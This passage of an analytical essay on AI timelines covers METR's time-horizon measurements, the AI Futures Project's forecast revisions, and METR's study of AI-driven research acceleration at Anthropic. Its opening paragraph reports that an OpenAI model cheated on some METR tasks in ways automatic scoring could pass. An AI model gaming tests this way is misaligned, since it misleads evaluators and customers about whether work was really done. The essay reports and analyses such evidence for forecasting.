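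In June 2026 METR had a further problem measuring GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. The gap is 4.6 doublings, which would take a year and a half at the recent pace and 2.6 years at the long-run pace. The cheating also shows a risk of automatic scoring, since a program that checks the final answer can pass work that an engineer would reject. A customer who wanted working software would count the cheating as failure.

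The data support human time as a measure of difficulty more than Marcus allows in *The latest AI scaling graph*, where he rejects that premise entirely. One of METR's tasks, a program to match payments across currencies and time zones, took experts nearly 24 hours on average, and Marcus doubts that this time is much of a guide to how hard the task is for a machine. In the 2025 study, however, human time explained about 83% of the variation in average success rates across tasks. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Outside that range it rises about as METR assumes. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

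Part of the rapid growth between GPT-4 and o1 may therefore have come from crossing a range of task lengths where the horizon was easier to extend. That cannot explain the growth since o1, whose horizon of 40 minutes was already past that range. The horizon then grew to 12 hours with Opus 4.6, which is 4.2 doublings in 14 months, or one every 3.4 months. Even if the true value for Opus 4.6 were at the bottom of its confidence interval, the horizon would have doubled every 4.7 months.

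### Tidy tasks and real work

A more serious doubt is whether the horizon applies to ordinary engineering. METR's tasks have a clear goal and an automatic check. Witkin lists other differences that METR acknowledges: the tasks involve no other people or AI agents, few limit resources, and few penalize mistakes. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 such factors of "messiness". Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. If that holds more widely, AI's horizon on messy work is shorter by some number of doublings and will reach the same length a few years later. However, even the messiest tasks were scored automatically.

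OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed tasks without help in its own research work.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. These results are far below METR's, in which a model from March 2026 completed three-hour tasks 80% of the time.

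In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do on real work, and that the gap is widening. A rough calculation supports the first claim and partly supports the second. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's four percentages, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical job lengths, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. It therefore doubled every five months, not much slower than the recent pace on METR's tasks. But the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The agents became much more likely to finish long jobs, but the length of job that OpenAI could confidently give them hardly changed.

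The 80% horizons are fragile because they are far shorter than any task in the data and each month's estimate depends on just two percentages. OpenAI's tasks may also have changed between March and October. Still, these estimates show how much the starting point matters. Growing from 16 minutes to one work-year takes nearly 13 doublings. Counting from October 2026, the horizon would reach a work-year in early 2031 if it doubled every four months, or in early 2034 if it doubled every 207 days. If the 80% horizon on real work kept growing as slowly as it seems to have done since March, it would reach a work-year in the 2040s.

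Two other recent tests found a gap between benchmark results and useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee. In METR's November update, as Newsroom America reports, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Deciding what to test resembles the requirements and architecture stages of a software project more than it resembles coding, so the horizon is the weakest guide to those stages.

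The time horizon is an even weaker guide to hardware design. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that the original tasks all involved software or research and that AI's abilities vary greatly between kinds of task.

### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who made the *Biological Anchors* forecast in 2020, predicted that the longest 50% horizon METR measured by the end of the year would be 24 hours. That was her median, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. The leading model's horizon was then about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she set her median higher because progress might have sped up.

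By 5 March she had withdrawn the forecast as much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR had estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, half her median forecast for the end of 2026, with ten months left. She did not take that figure literally and gave more weight to the model's results on the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. It had completed 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Outside METR's tests, AI agents had also written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), which would take a person weeks or months. Her new guess for the end of 2026 was more than 100 hours.

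METR's result of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview is compatible with both of Cotra's forecasts, so it could not confirm the new one. Her change of mind is still informative, because she had tried to allow for faster progress and concluded within seven weeks that she had not allowed enough.

She also questioned whether a work-year is a sensible target. Several people can't usefully share the job of finding one bug, because each step depends on the one before. But a month-long project divides fairly well, and a project of several years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might act as managers and assign the pieces to others, and the length of the whole project would stop mattering. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is only 4.7 doublings short of 80 hours, which AI would reach in late 2027 at the recent pace and late 2028 at the long-run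 pace.

Cotra doubts that this would fully work. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that workers can do without understanding the whole might take two months. An 80% horizon of two months would arrive in mid-2028 at the recent pace or around the start of 2030 at the long-run pace. Both dates are still earlier than those for a work-year, so if she is right about how projects divide, the table of targets gives dates that are too late for large projects.

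### Whether the pace will hold

All of these dates assume a constant doubling time. One reason to expect a slowdown is that much of the recent gain may have come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and the training process rewards successful attempts. AI companies at first used only a small share of their computing power for this, so they could increase it quickly. Raising the share from 1% to 50% is a fifty-fold increase, but after that it can at most double, and further growth requires more total computing power. The essay *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the horizon grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since, and forecasts that growth will return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

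If the horizon grew tenfold in the year after March 2026 and threefold each year after that, it would reach one work-year around the start of 2031. If it kept growing tenfold each year, it would reach one work-year at the start of 2029. So even if the argument is right, the delay would be about two years, and the date would still fall before the mid-2030s.

The evidence that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration is mixed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought scaling up reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Companies did scale it up, but no very large jump followed. He estimates that the horizon's doubling time fell from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025. If large increases in reinforcement learning sped up progress only modestly, reaching its limits should also slow progress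 only modestly. For engineering, a more important limit may be that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so it could keep extending the horizon on easily checked tasks while judgement improves slowly.

One argument for faster growth is that AI contributes to its own development. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR's study of Anthropic found the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before October 2025. The doubling time would also have to shrink for AI ever to outperform skilled people on tasks of every length, because such a system would have no finite horizon, and steady doubling always produces a finite one. Cotra's point about dividing up long projects suggests that each doubling might become easier than the one before, which could shorten the doubling time.

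Small changes in the doubling time add up over nine doublings. The next table gives the date when AI could complete work-year-long tasks with 80% success if each doubling takes 10% less time than the previous one, the same time, or 10% more.

| First doubling takes | Each 10% shorter | Constant | Each 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | spring 2028 | spring 2029 | start of 2031 |
| 207 days | autumn 2029 | mid-2031 | spring 2034 |

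If progress starts at the long-run pace, a mild and steady slowdown is therefore enough to move the date close to the mid-2030s. If it starts at the recent pace, the slowdown must be much sharper, with each doubling taking about a quarter longer than the one before. The first doubling would then take four months and the ninth about two years.

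## A model of coding automation and its revisions

Extrapolating a doubling time works only while the causes of past progress keep growing at the same rate. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released at the end of December 2025, represents computing power, human researchers, and the help that AI gives those researchers as separate causes. It replaced a simpler model that the group published in April 2025 alongside AI 2027, a fictional scenario of the coming years. The group has revised its forecasts three times since December, and its forecast dates have moved from the early 2030s to 2027.

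### How the model produces a date

In the model, an AI system's ability depends on a single quantity, effective compute, which is the number of calculations used to train the system multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If a company doubles the calculations and also finds methods that need only a third as many to reach the same ability, effective compute rises sixfold.

To predict when an automated coder will arrive, a forecaster must first estimate how much effective compute it would require. In the December version, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forecaster relates METR's time horizons to effective compute, guesses the time horizon an automated coder would have, and finds the corresponding level of effective compute. The model then projects when effective compute will reach that level.

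Growth may be slower than projected if companies run short of chips, money, energy or recruits. It may be faster if AI speeds up research into more efficient training methods, because the resulting increase in effective compute would produce better AI, which would speed up the research again.

Computing power limits this feedback. Suppose a company needs five days to program a research idea and five days to run it on its computers. If AI halves the programming time, the cycle falls from ten days to seven and a half, so the company gets results 1.33 times as fast. Even if programming took no time, the cycle would last five days unless the company bought more computers or chose its experiments better. New ideas also get harder to find, so a lasting increase in research effort doesn't produce an equal lasting increase in the rate of progress.

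| Input | Meaning | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Calculations used to train the leading company's best model | Earlier |
| Experiment compute | Computing power for trying out research ideas | Earlier |
| Human labour | The company's programmers and researchers | Earlier |
| Coding uplift | How many times more coding work people do with AI than without it | Earlier |
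| Research taste | Skill at choosing and interpreting experiments; a top researcher's choices are worth about four times a median researcher's | Earlier, mainly for the superhuman AI researcher |
| Difficulty of finding ideas | How much extra research each further gain in efficiency takes | Later |
| Doubling difficulty | How much harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last | Later |
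| Automated-coder requirement | The horizon, or other measure, at which AI would qualify | Later |

Nobody knows most of these values well, so each forecaster gives a range for every value. A computer draws one value from each range, runs the model, and repeats this many times. The model's probability that the automated coder arrives by 2030 is the share of runs in which it does. Some ranges are based on data, and the group describes the others as "intuitive guesses".

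The resulting spread covers uncertainty about the inputs but not the possibility that the equations are wrong. The forecasters allow for that possibility by adjusting the model's result using their own judgement, so their published forecasts can differ from it by a year or more. In December Eli Lifland moved his median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly because of unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his from 2029 to 2030.

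### AI 2027 and the "delay" of December 2025

The published medians are for three different milestones, so the rows of the next table are not strictly comparable. Brendan Halstead joined as a forecaster in August 2026.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 (for AGI) | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | 2030 | mid-2032 | – |
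| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo had worked on policy at OpenAI before founding the group. In the scenario, as one of its writers summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents start to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, AI passes the human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. The milestone in the accompanying model was the superhuman coder, which is more demanding than the automated coder. A superhuman coder is an AI system as productive as a company would be if every programmer were as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies.

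Staff at FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote the timeline, thought its dates were too early. Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) explained why in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*: experiments can take weeks or months, programmers need to know a great deal about their organisation, and companies may put paying customers ahead of automating their own research. FutureSearch (2025) later recalled predicting that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters thought. Those forecasters' model gave 2027 or 2028, so FutureSearch's prediction implies a date between 2031 and the mid-2030s.

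The December model went part of the way towards these critics. With Lifland's central inputs, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031, and the group divided the five years roughly as follows:

- two years because AI gives less help to research before it can code on its own
- one year from slower growth in computing power and staff
- one year from counting experiment compute, which the old model had left out
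- one year from new estimates of other inputs, mainly those governing the time horizon.

Most of the change therefore came from correcting the model. The old version's makers had unknowingly assumed that ideas never get harder to find, and a programming error had exaggerated AI's early contribution. An outside critic, titotal, had already found many faults in that version, and wrote in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025) that most of his objections still applied after a first round of corrections in June.

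Newspapers described the new model as a postponement. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the forecast for autonomous coding had moved from 2027 into the 2030s, with superintelligence in 2034. This overstated the change, because it compared the year in the scenario with a median from the new model. The article also quotes Kokotajlo saying that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published the scenario. Lifland's median moved from 2030 to mid-2032, although the second date is for the slightly easier milestone.

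Kokotajlo had begun to give later dates in public that autumn, and Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took this as support for his view that AI 2027 was "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He argued that AI policy and investment needed rethinking, and added that even Kokotajlo now doubted AGI would come this decade. A year later, Kokotajlo's forecast was back to 2027. This return is as weak a guide to when AGI will arrive as his 2025 change of mind was, unless the reasons behind it hold up.

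### Earlier dates in April and August 2026

In April, AI Futures Project moved both median forecasts for an automated coder about a year and a half earlier. Its forecasters adopted METR's revised task set and added three new models. They also shortened their estimates of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo was impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

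That last change reflects a new guess about the time horizon an automated coder would need, not a forecast of faster progress. It accounts for up to a third of his revision, because going from a one-year horizon to a three-year one takes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace. The group conceded in August that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

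In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added two other ways of setting the requirement. They prefer the one that uses coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. As with time horizons, they use the doubling time to calculate how long it will take to meet the requirement.

Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift when the automated coder arrives at 20. The doubling time applies to the uplift's excess over 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The target is presumably high because a few difficult tasks hold up the rest, and by the time AI can manage those, it is already doing the easier work extremely fast.

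Changing one or two inputs at a time shows which of them matter.

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Target uplift | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (Anthropic staff survey, April 2026) | 3.5 months | 20 | May 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 (the full model's value) | September 2028 |
| 1.2 (top of a METR study's range) | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | early 2030 |
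| 1.04 (bottom of the same range) | 5 months | 20 | spring 2030 |

Even the lowest estimate of today's uplift gives a date well before the mid-2030s. Kokotajlo's other inputs would give mid-2035 only if the excess doubled every 25 months, five times as slowly as he assumes. So the method depends above all on recent growth continuing, and forecasters have only a short record of that growth.

The second new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's yearly revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The forecasters extend that relation and guess how much revenue a company would have when it develops the automated coder. They expect revenue to grow fivefold to sevenfold a year, more slowly than Anthropic's recent tenfold.

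Kokotajlo was struck that the methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizon gave him nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one person chose the inputs for all three methods and they share one projection of effective compute. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that unconscious bias towards existing views may have played a role, and discloses that Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before settling his inputs for it.

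The August medians also hide large differences in spread.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo would have been surprised to see an automated coder first arrive in the mid-2030s. Halstead gave a 60% chance of one by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, after lowering both figures because the model's forecast seemed overconfident. Halstead's numbers put roughly a tenth of the probability between 2033 and 2037. Lifland gave far more probability to the 2040s and later. His median was 26 months from Kokotajlo's, but their 90th percentiles were 40 years apart.

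### The forecast of 10 November 2026

The November revision began with METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, even Kokotajlo had given that milestone only a 50% chance before 2029.

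A pace of 1.7 implies much more than employees who are 1.7 times as productive. In the ten-day research cycle, making the whole cycle 1.7 times as fast would require cutting the five days of programming to less than one, unless AI also improves the choice of experiments. Kokotajlo's August estimate of coding uplift was 2, which would make that cycle only 1.33 times as fast. Either AI was already helping researchers far more in August than he thought, or the November estimate is too high.

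The post gives several routes to a date.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a pace of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
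| Tom Davidson's simplified feedback model | Some time in 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The research-taste method extends the recent rate of improvement until AI matches the best human researcher. It gives two dates, one that allows for uncertainty in the inputs and one that doesn't. It needs no further acceleration, because the recent rate is already well above the historical one. Some earlier evidence suggested that AI had come far on this skill. In August, Halstead cited preliminary, unpublished results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers.

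The method based on the capabilities index relies on the observation that each extra point now adds more uplift than it used to. It gives December 2027 if the staff's reports of uplift are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago, which would make the recent rise steeper. Davidson's model reaches superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software can sustain accelerating progress without more computing power. The other simple methods leave out the feedback from automation, so their dates could be too late if that feedback is strong. The staff may also be overstating their uplift, in which case the methods that use their reports give dates that are too early.

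The forecasters got the February 2027 date for the superhuman AI researcher by discarding most of the model's runs. They kept only those in which AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 by November 2026. In the typical remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. When the forecasters also required a pace of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because the runs kept by the first filter had been growing faster than that. The February date is a weak basis for planning because it shifts when the filter includes one more estimate.

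Most of these methods extrapolate about a year of evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is also weaker evidence than the number of rows suggests. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warned that they may have made modelling errors, but they do not think such errors would change the broad conclusion.

They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such a system would match top experts at virtually every mental task, including the computer-based parts of chip and aircraft design. But the December documentation calls the model's step from skill at AI research to general ability very rough, so the forecast for hardware design is much weaker than the one for AI research.

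### A miss of less than 4%

Less than three months before the November post, Kokotajlo's version of the model gave under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November, and the other versions gave even lower chances.

The miss is strong evidence that the intervals were too narrow, though not proof, since an event with a 4% chance happens one time in 25. If a better model would have put the chance at 20%, this result should multiply the odds in favour of that model by at least five. A forecast made in August for November fails mostly because the forecaster misjudged the situation at the time, whereas a ten-year forecast can fail because the world changes. Every later date in the model depends on how the forecaster judged that starting situation.

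Ryan Greenblatt, who was outside the group, made the same error. According to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI.) Kokotajlo had used Greenblatt's private estimate of uplift to set his August inputs, so the two errors are not independent.

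The acceleration that the model missed is also an estimate, and METR would not be surprised if the total acceleration were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. If it were 1.3 and AI caused 80% of it, the part due to AI would be about 1.24, and the August model might have been roughly right. The filtered forecast uses a fixed value of 1.7, so its date of February 2027 does not reflect this uncertainty.

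The August intervals were probably too narrow, especially Kokotajlo's, which placed 80% of the probability within a little over three years. The natural correction is to move the median earlier and widen the intervals at both ends. Lifland and colleagues considered wrong inputs and faults in the model's structure, among other possible causes of the error, but reached no firm conclusion. Until the cause is known, nobody can tell whether a corrected model's forecast would differ by months or by years.

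### Objections and replies

METR's research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) objects that the model has 33 adjustable inputs, and that one of them, the doubling difficulty, can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The note's alternative model has eight adjustable inputs.

A little arithmetic shows why this input has so much influence. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time before it, then all the doublings together, however many there are, take T ÷ (1 − r) months. With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 3.3 years if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, after 6.7 years if it is 5% shorter, and after 16.7 years if it is 2% shorter. METR's measurements are far too noisy to distinguish between 2% and 10%. (The model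 applies the shortening to effective compute and not to calendar time, but the sensitivity is similar.)

Kokotajlo had tested this in December. With plain exponential growth and his other inputs unchanged, the automated coder arrived in 2034, five years later than in his main run. With the faster doubling time of about four months, it arrived in 2030. So less than a year ago, the model needed only steady growth at the slower pace to produce a date in the mid-2030s. The forecasters added the uplift method partly to answer this objection, because they expect faster-than-exponential growth to matter much less for uplift than for time horizons.

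The medians also change a lot between revisions. Kokotajlo's for the automated coder moved more than two years earlier between December and August, and Lifland's for the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 between August and November. The group responds that forecasts should change with the evidence, and it opened the April update with a reminder that it had promised to revise in both directions. Most of these distributions are wide, so moves of a year or two are not alarming in themselves. The direction of the revisions is more of a problem, as it is with the surveys of researchers. In December, Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information and already expected his next revision to be towards earlier dates.

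The objection to relying on self-reports is harder to answer. Anthropic's staff put their average coding uplift at 1.25 in one survey, and seven months later they put it at 4. METR's study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought those figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. An earlier METR study had found that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Kokotajlo and his colleagues reply that such a bias would substantially distort the estimated growth rate only if the bias grew over time.

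The reply is reasonable, but the bias could plausibly have grown, since enthusiasm tends to rise when an impressive model appears. If the true uplift at the second survey was 2, the excess over 1 had doubled twice rather than 3.6 times. After the forecasters' correction for an unusually strong model, the doubling time becomes about six months instead of 3.5 months. That would put Kokotajlo's automated coder around the end of 2028. Correcting for inflated reports could therefore make the forecast some months later, but could not by itself move it to the mid-2030s.

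### Grading the scenario

The group has also checked its forecasts by comparing events with the AI 2027 scenario. It estimates how fast each measurable quantity has moved relative to the scenario, then combines these rates into an overall pace. At a pace of 75%, an event the scenario placed 18 months after publication would happen after 24 months. In April the group put the overall pace at about 65%, which implied an automated coder in 2028. By August its estimate was 70–90%, and Kokotajlo's figure of 75% implied an automated coder in mid-2027.

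The 65% figure depends on which quantities are counted. Second Thoughts, a blog, objected that it came mainly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while uplift had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue, then at 80% of the predicted level, had since exceeded the prediction. According to the August update, the group had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began, which makes later progress on uplift look worse.

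The scenario's other predictions varied in accuracy. It put Chinese AI about six months behind the American leader, and the group now measures a gap of about four months. But China has not merged its AI projects into one national effort, which the scenario predicted would happen by mid-2026, and the leading American companies are less secure than it predicted. The largest numerical error was in the forecast of public attention to AI, which does not directly affect how fast the technology improves.

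In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded that, if METR is right, AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. In the earlier grading, it had been the quantity furthest behind. Such a large reversal within a year could mean that AI has become much more useful to researchers, or that nobody yet measures its usefulness well.

### Responses to the November post

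Not all sympathetic readers accepted the new date. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi gives a somewhat less than 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development. He thinks the evidence for faster progress had been visible for months, and that people who made a large revision in November should have made most of it earlier.

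Naam, by contrast, reports that AI agents at Google reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes, and calculates that AI 2027 overstates the length of task AI can do in real research by more than a hundredfold. He grants that AI 2027 had warned of a gap between benchmarks and real work. Closing a hundredfold gap would take 6.6 doublings of the time horizon, or 2.2 years at its recent pace and 3.8 years at its long-run pace. The November methods rely much less on task length than AI 2027 did, so this criticism weakens the older forecasts more than the new one. Lifland and colleagues still need to explain how AI can be speeding up research so much while it reliably completes only short tasks.

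The evidence from Anthropic may also not apply elsewhere. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI used a measure similar to METR's and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. If OpenAI's result better reflects the industry, the November dates lose their main support. The August forecasts would then be the better guide, with medians for the automated coder from November 2027 to January 2030.

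## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

The forecasts for 2027 depend heavily on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR was at the company from 12 August to 29 October to establish whether its models were improving faster than before and whether AI was the cause. In a passage translated into German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR reasoned that a large acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power, so some other input would have had to grow remarkably fast.

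### How METR measured the acceleration

METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied data that Anthropic does not publish, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the team use Anthropic's models for the work for free. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models.

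The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's central estimate is that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade.

METR and Anthropic have published several figures close to 2, and they describe different things.

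| Acceleration | What the figure describes |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | METR's central estimate from AECI scores |
| 1.5 to 2.8 | The 95% confidence interval around that estimate |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The results of other ways to analyse the benchmarks |
| 1.4 | The result when METR includes other developers' models |
| 1.3 or 3 | Values of the true acceleration that would not surprise METR |
| 1.7 | An earlier estimate, in Anthropic's documentation for its model Haiku 5.5 |

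METR said only that neither 1.3 nor 3 would surprise it, and it attached no probability to the range. Press accounts have been less precise: Infobae reported that the real figure could lie between 1.3 and 3, and Zvi abbreviates the two numbers as a confidence interval.

METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic has not released. Three of them finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The unreleased models make it hard to argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. As Zvi explains, someone who looked only at public models could argue this. However, nobody outside Anthropic can test the unreleased models.

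The result of 1.4 is the most important challenge to the central estimate. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it was. In the invented example, an earlier rate of 13.6 points a year instead of 10 would reduce 1.9 to 1.4. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's scores are the better guide. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's team disagreed about the overall picture, but that most of them settled on a doubling.

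### Why faster growth in computing power is an unlikely cause

METR, which had access to Anthropic's training compute records, is confident that the company did not get the acceleration by increasing its training compute faster than before. Those records are not public, but published estimates give an idea of how large the increase would have to be. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects industry-wide figures. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and the efficiency of training methods has roughly tripled each year. Doubling either one adds about 4.5 points to Epoch's index.

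With compute growing 4.5-fold a year, these figures imply that compute adds about 10 points a year and efficiency adds 7. Multiplying the 17-point total by 1.9 through compute alone would require compute to grow nearly 50-fold a year. Such an increase would be obvious in the company's records, so METR's confidence is easy to accept even though the evidence is private.

By the same arithmetic, if compute kept growing at its old rate, efficiency must have improved about 30-fold in a year, compared with the usual threefold. This could mean that Anthropic's research has been transformed, or that AECI overstates the gain because its tasks are easy to check and companies can train for them. Both may be partly true.

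### How much of it AI caused

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, or 0.7 of the 0.9 above the old pace. The AI Futures Project's pace of 1.7 is based on this guess and includes only the acceleration caused by AI, while the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 includes acceleration from all causes.

METR could not directly measure how much of the speedup came from AI, because there is no version of Anthropic working without AI to compare against. It ruled out compute as the cause, and Anthropic staff reported large benefits from AI, consistent with AI doubling the pace. But METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

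Anthropic said it was confident that the gains it had identified in Mythos Preview came from human research, without significant help from the AI models available at the time. It said it had confirmed this by interviewing the people involved. The essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which quotes this explanation, suggests that more training compute probably contributed too. Mythos Preview falls within the period in which METR found faster progress, so some of the 1.9 comes from an advance that Anthropic credits to people. AI's share could be 80% today only if it grew quickly afterwards.

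Progress has also sped up before, and AI was probably not the cause. Epoch AI found that progress on three of its four measures of capability sped up when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. Scores for those models rose two to three times as fast as scores for other models. Companies had also started to use more computing power for each answer and more reinforcement learning in training. A change of method can therefore speed up progress by at least as much as METR found at Anthropic, and the speedup may fade once companies have exploited the method.

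### What readers must take on trust

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had removed material, and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. But it admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, especially on AI's share of the acceleration and on the absence of obstacles to further progress, because Anthropic removed METR's analysis of those obstacles. Even the full report might not settle the matter, since METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to combine it.

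In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that disclosing them would help other companies accelerate too.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the study appeared, so it had a reason to overstate its speed. But METR judged that the public version of the company's August 2026 risk report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That version described a large gain in research speed from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, gave a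 central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

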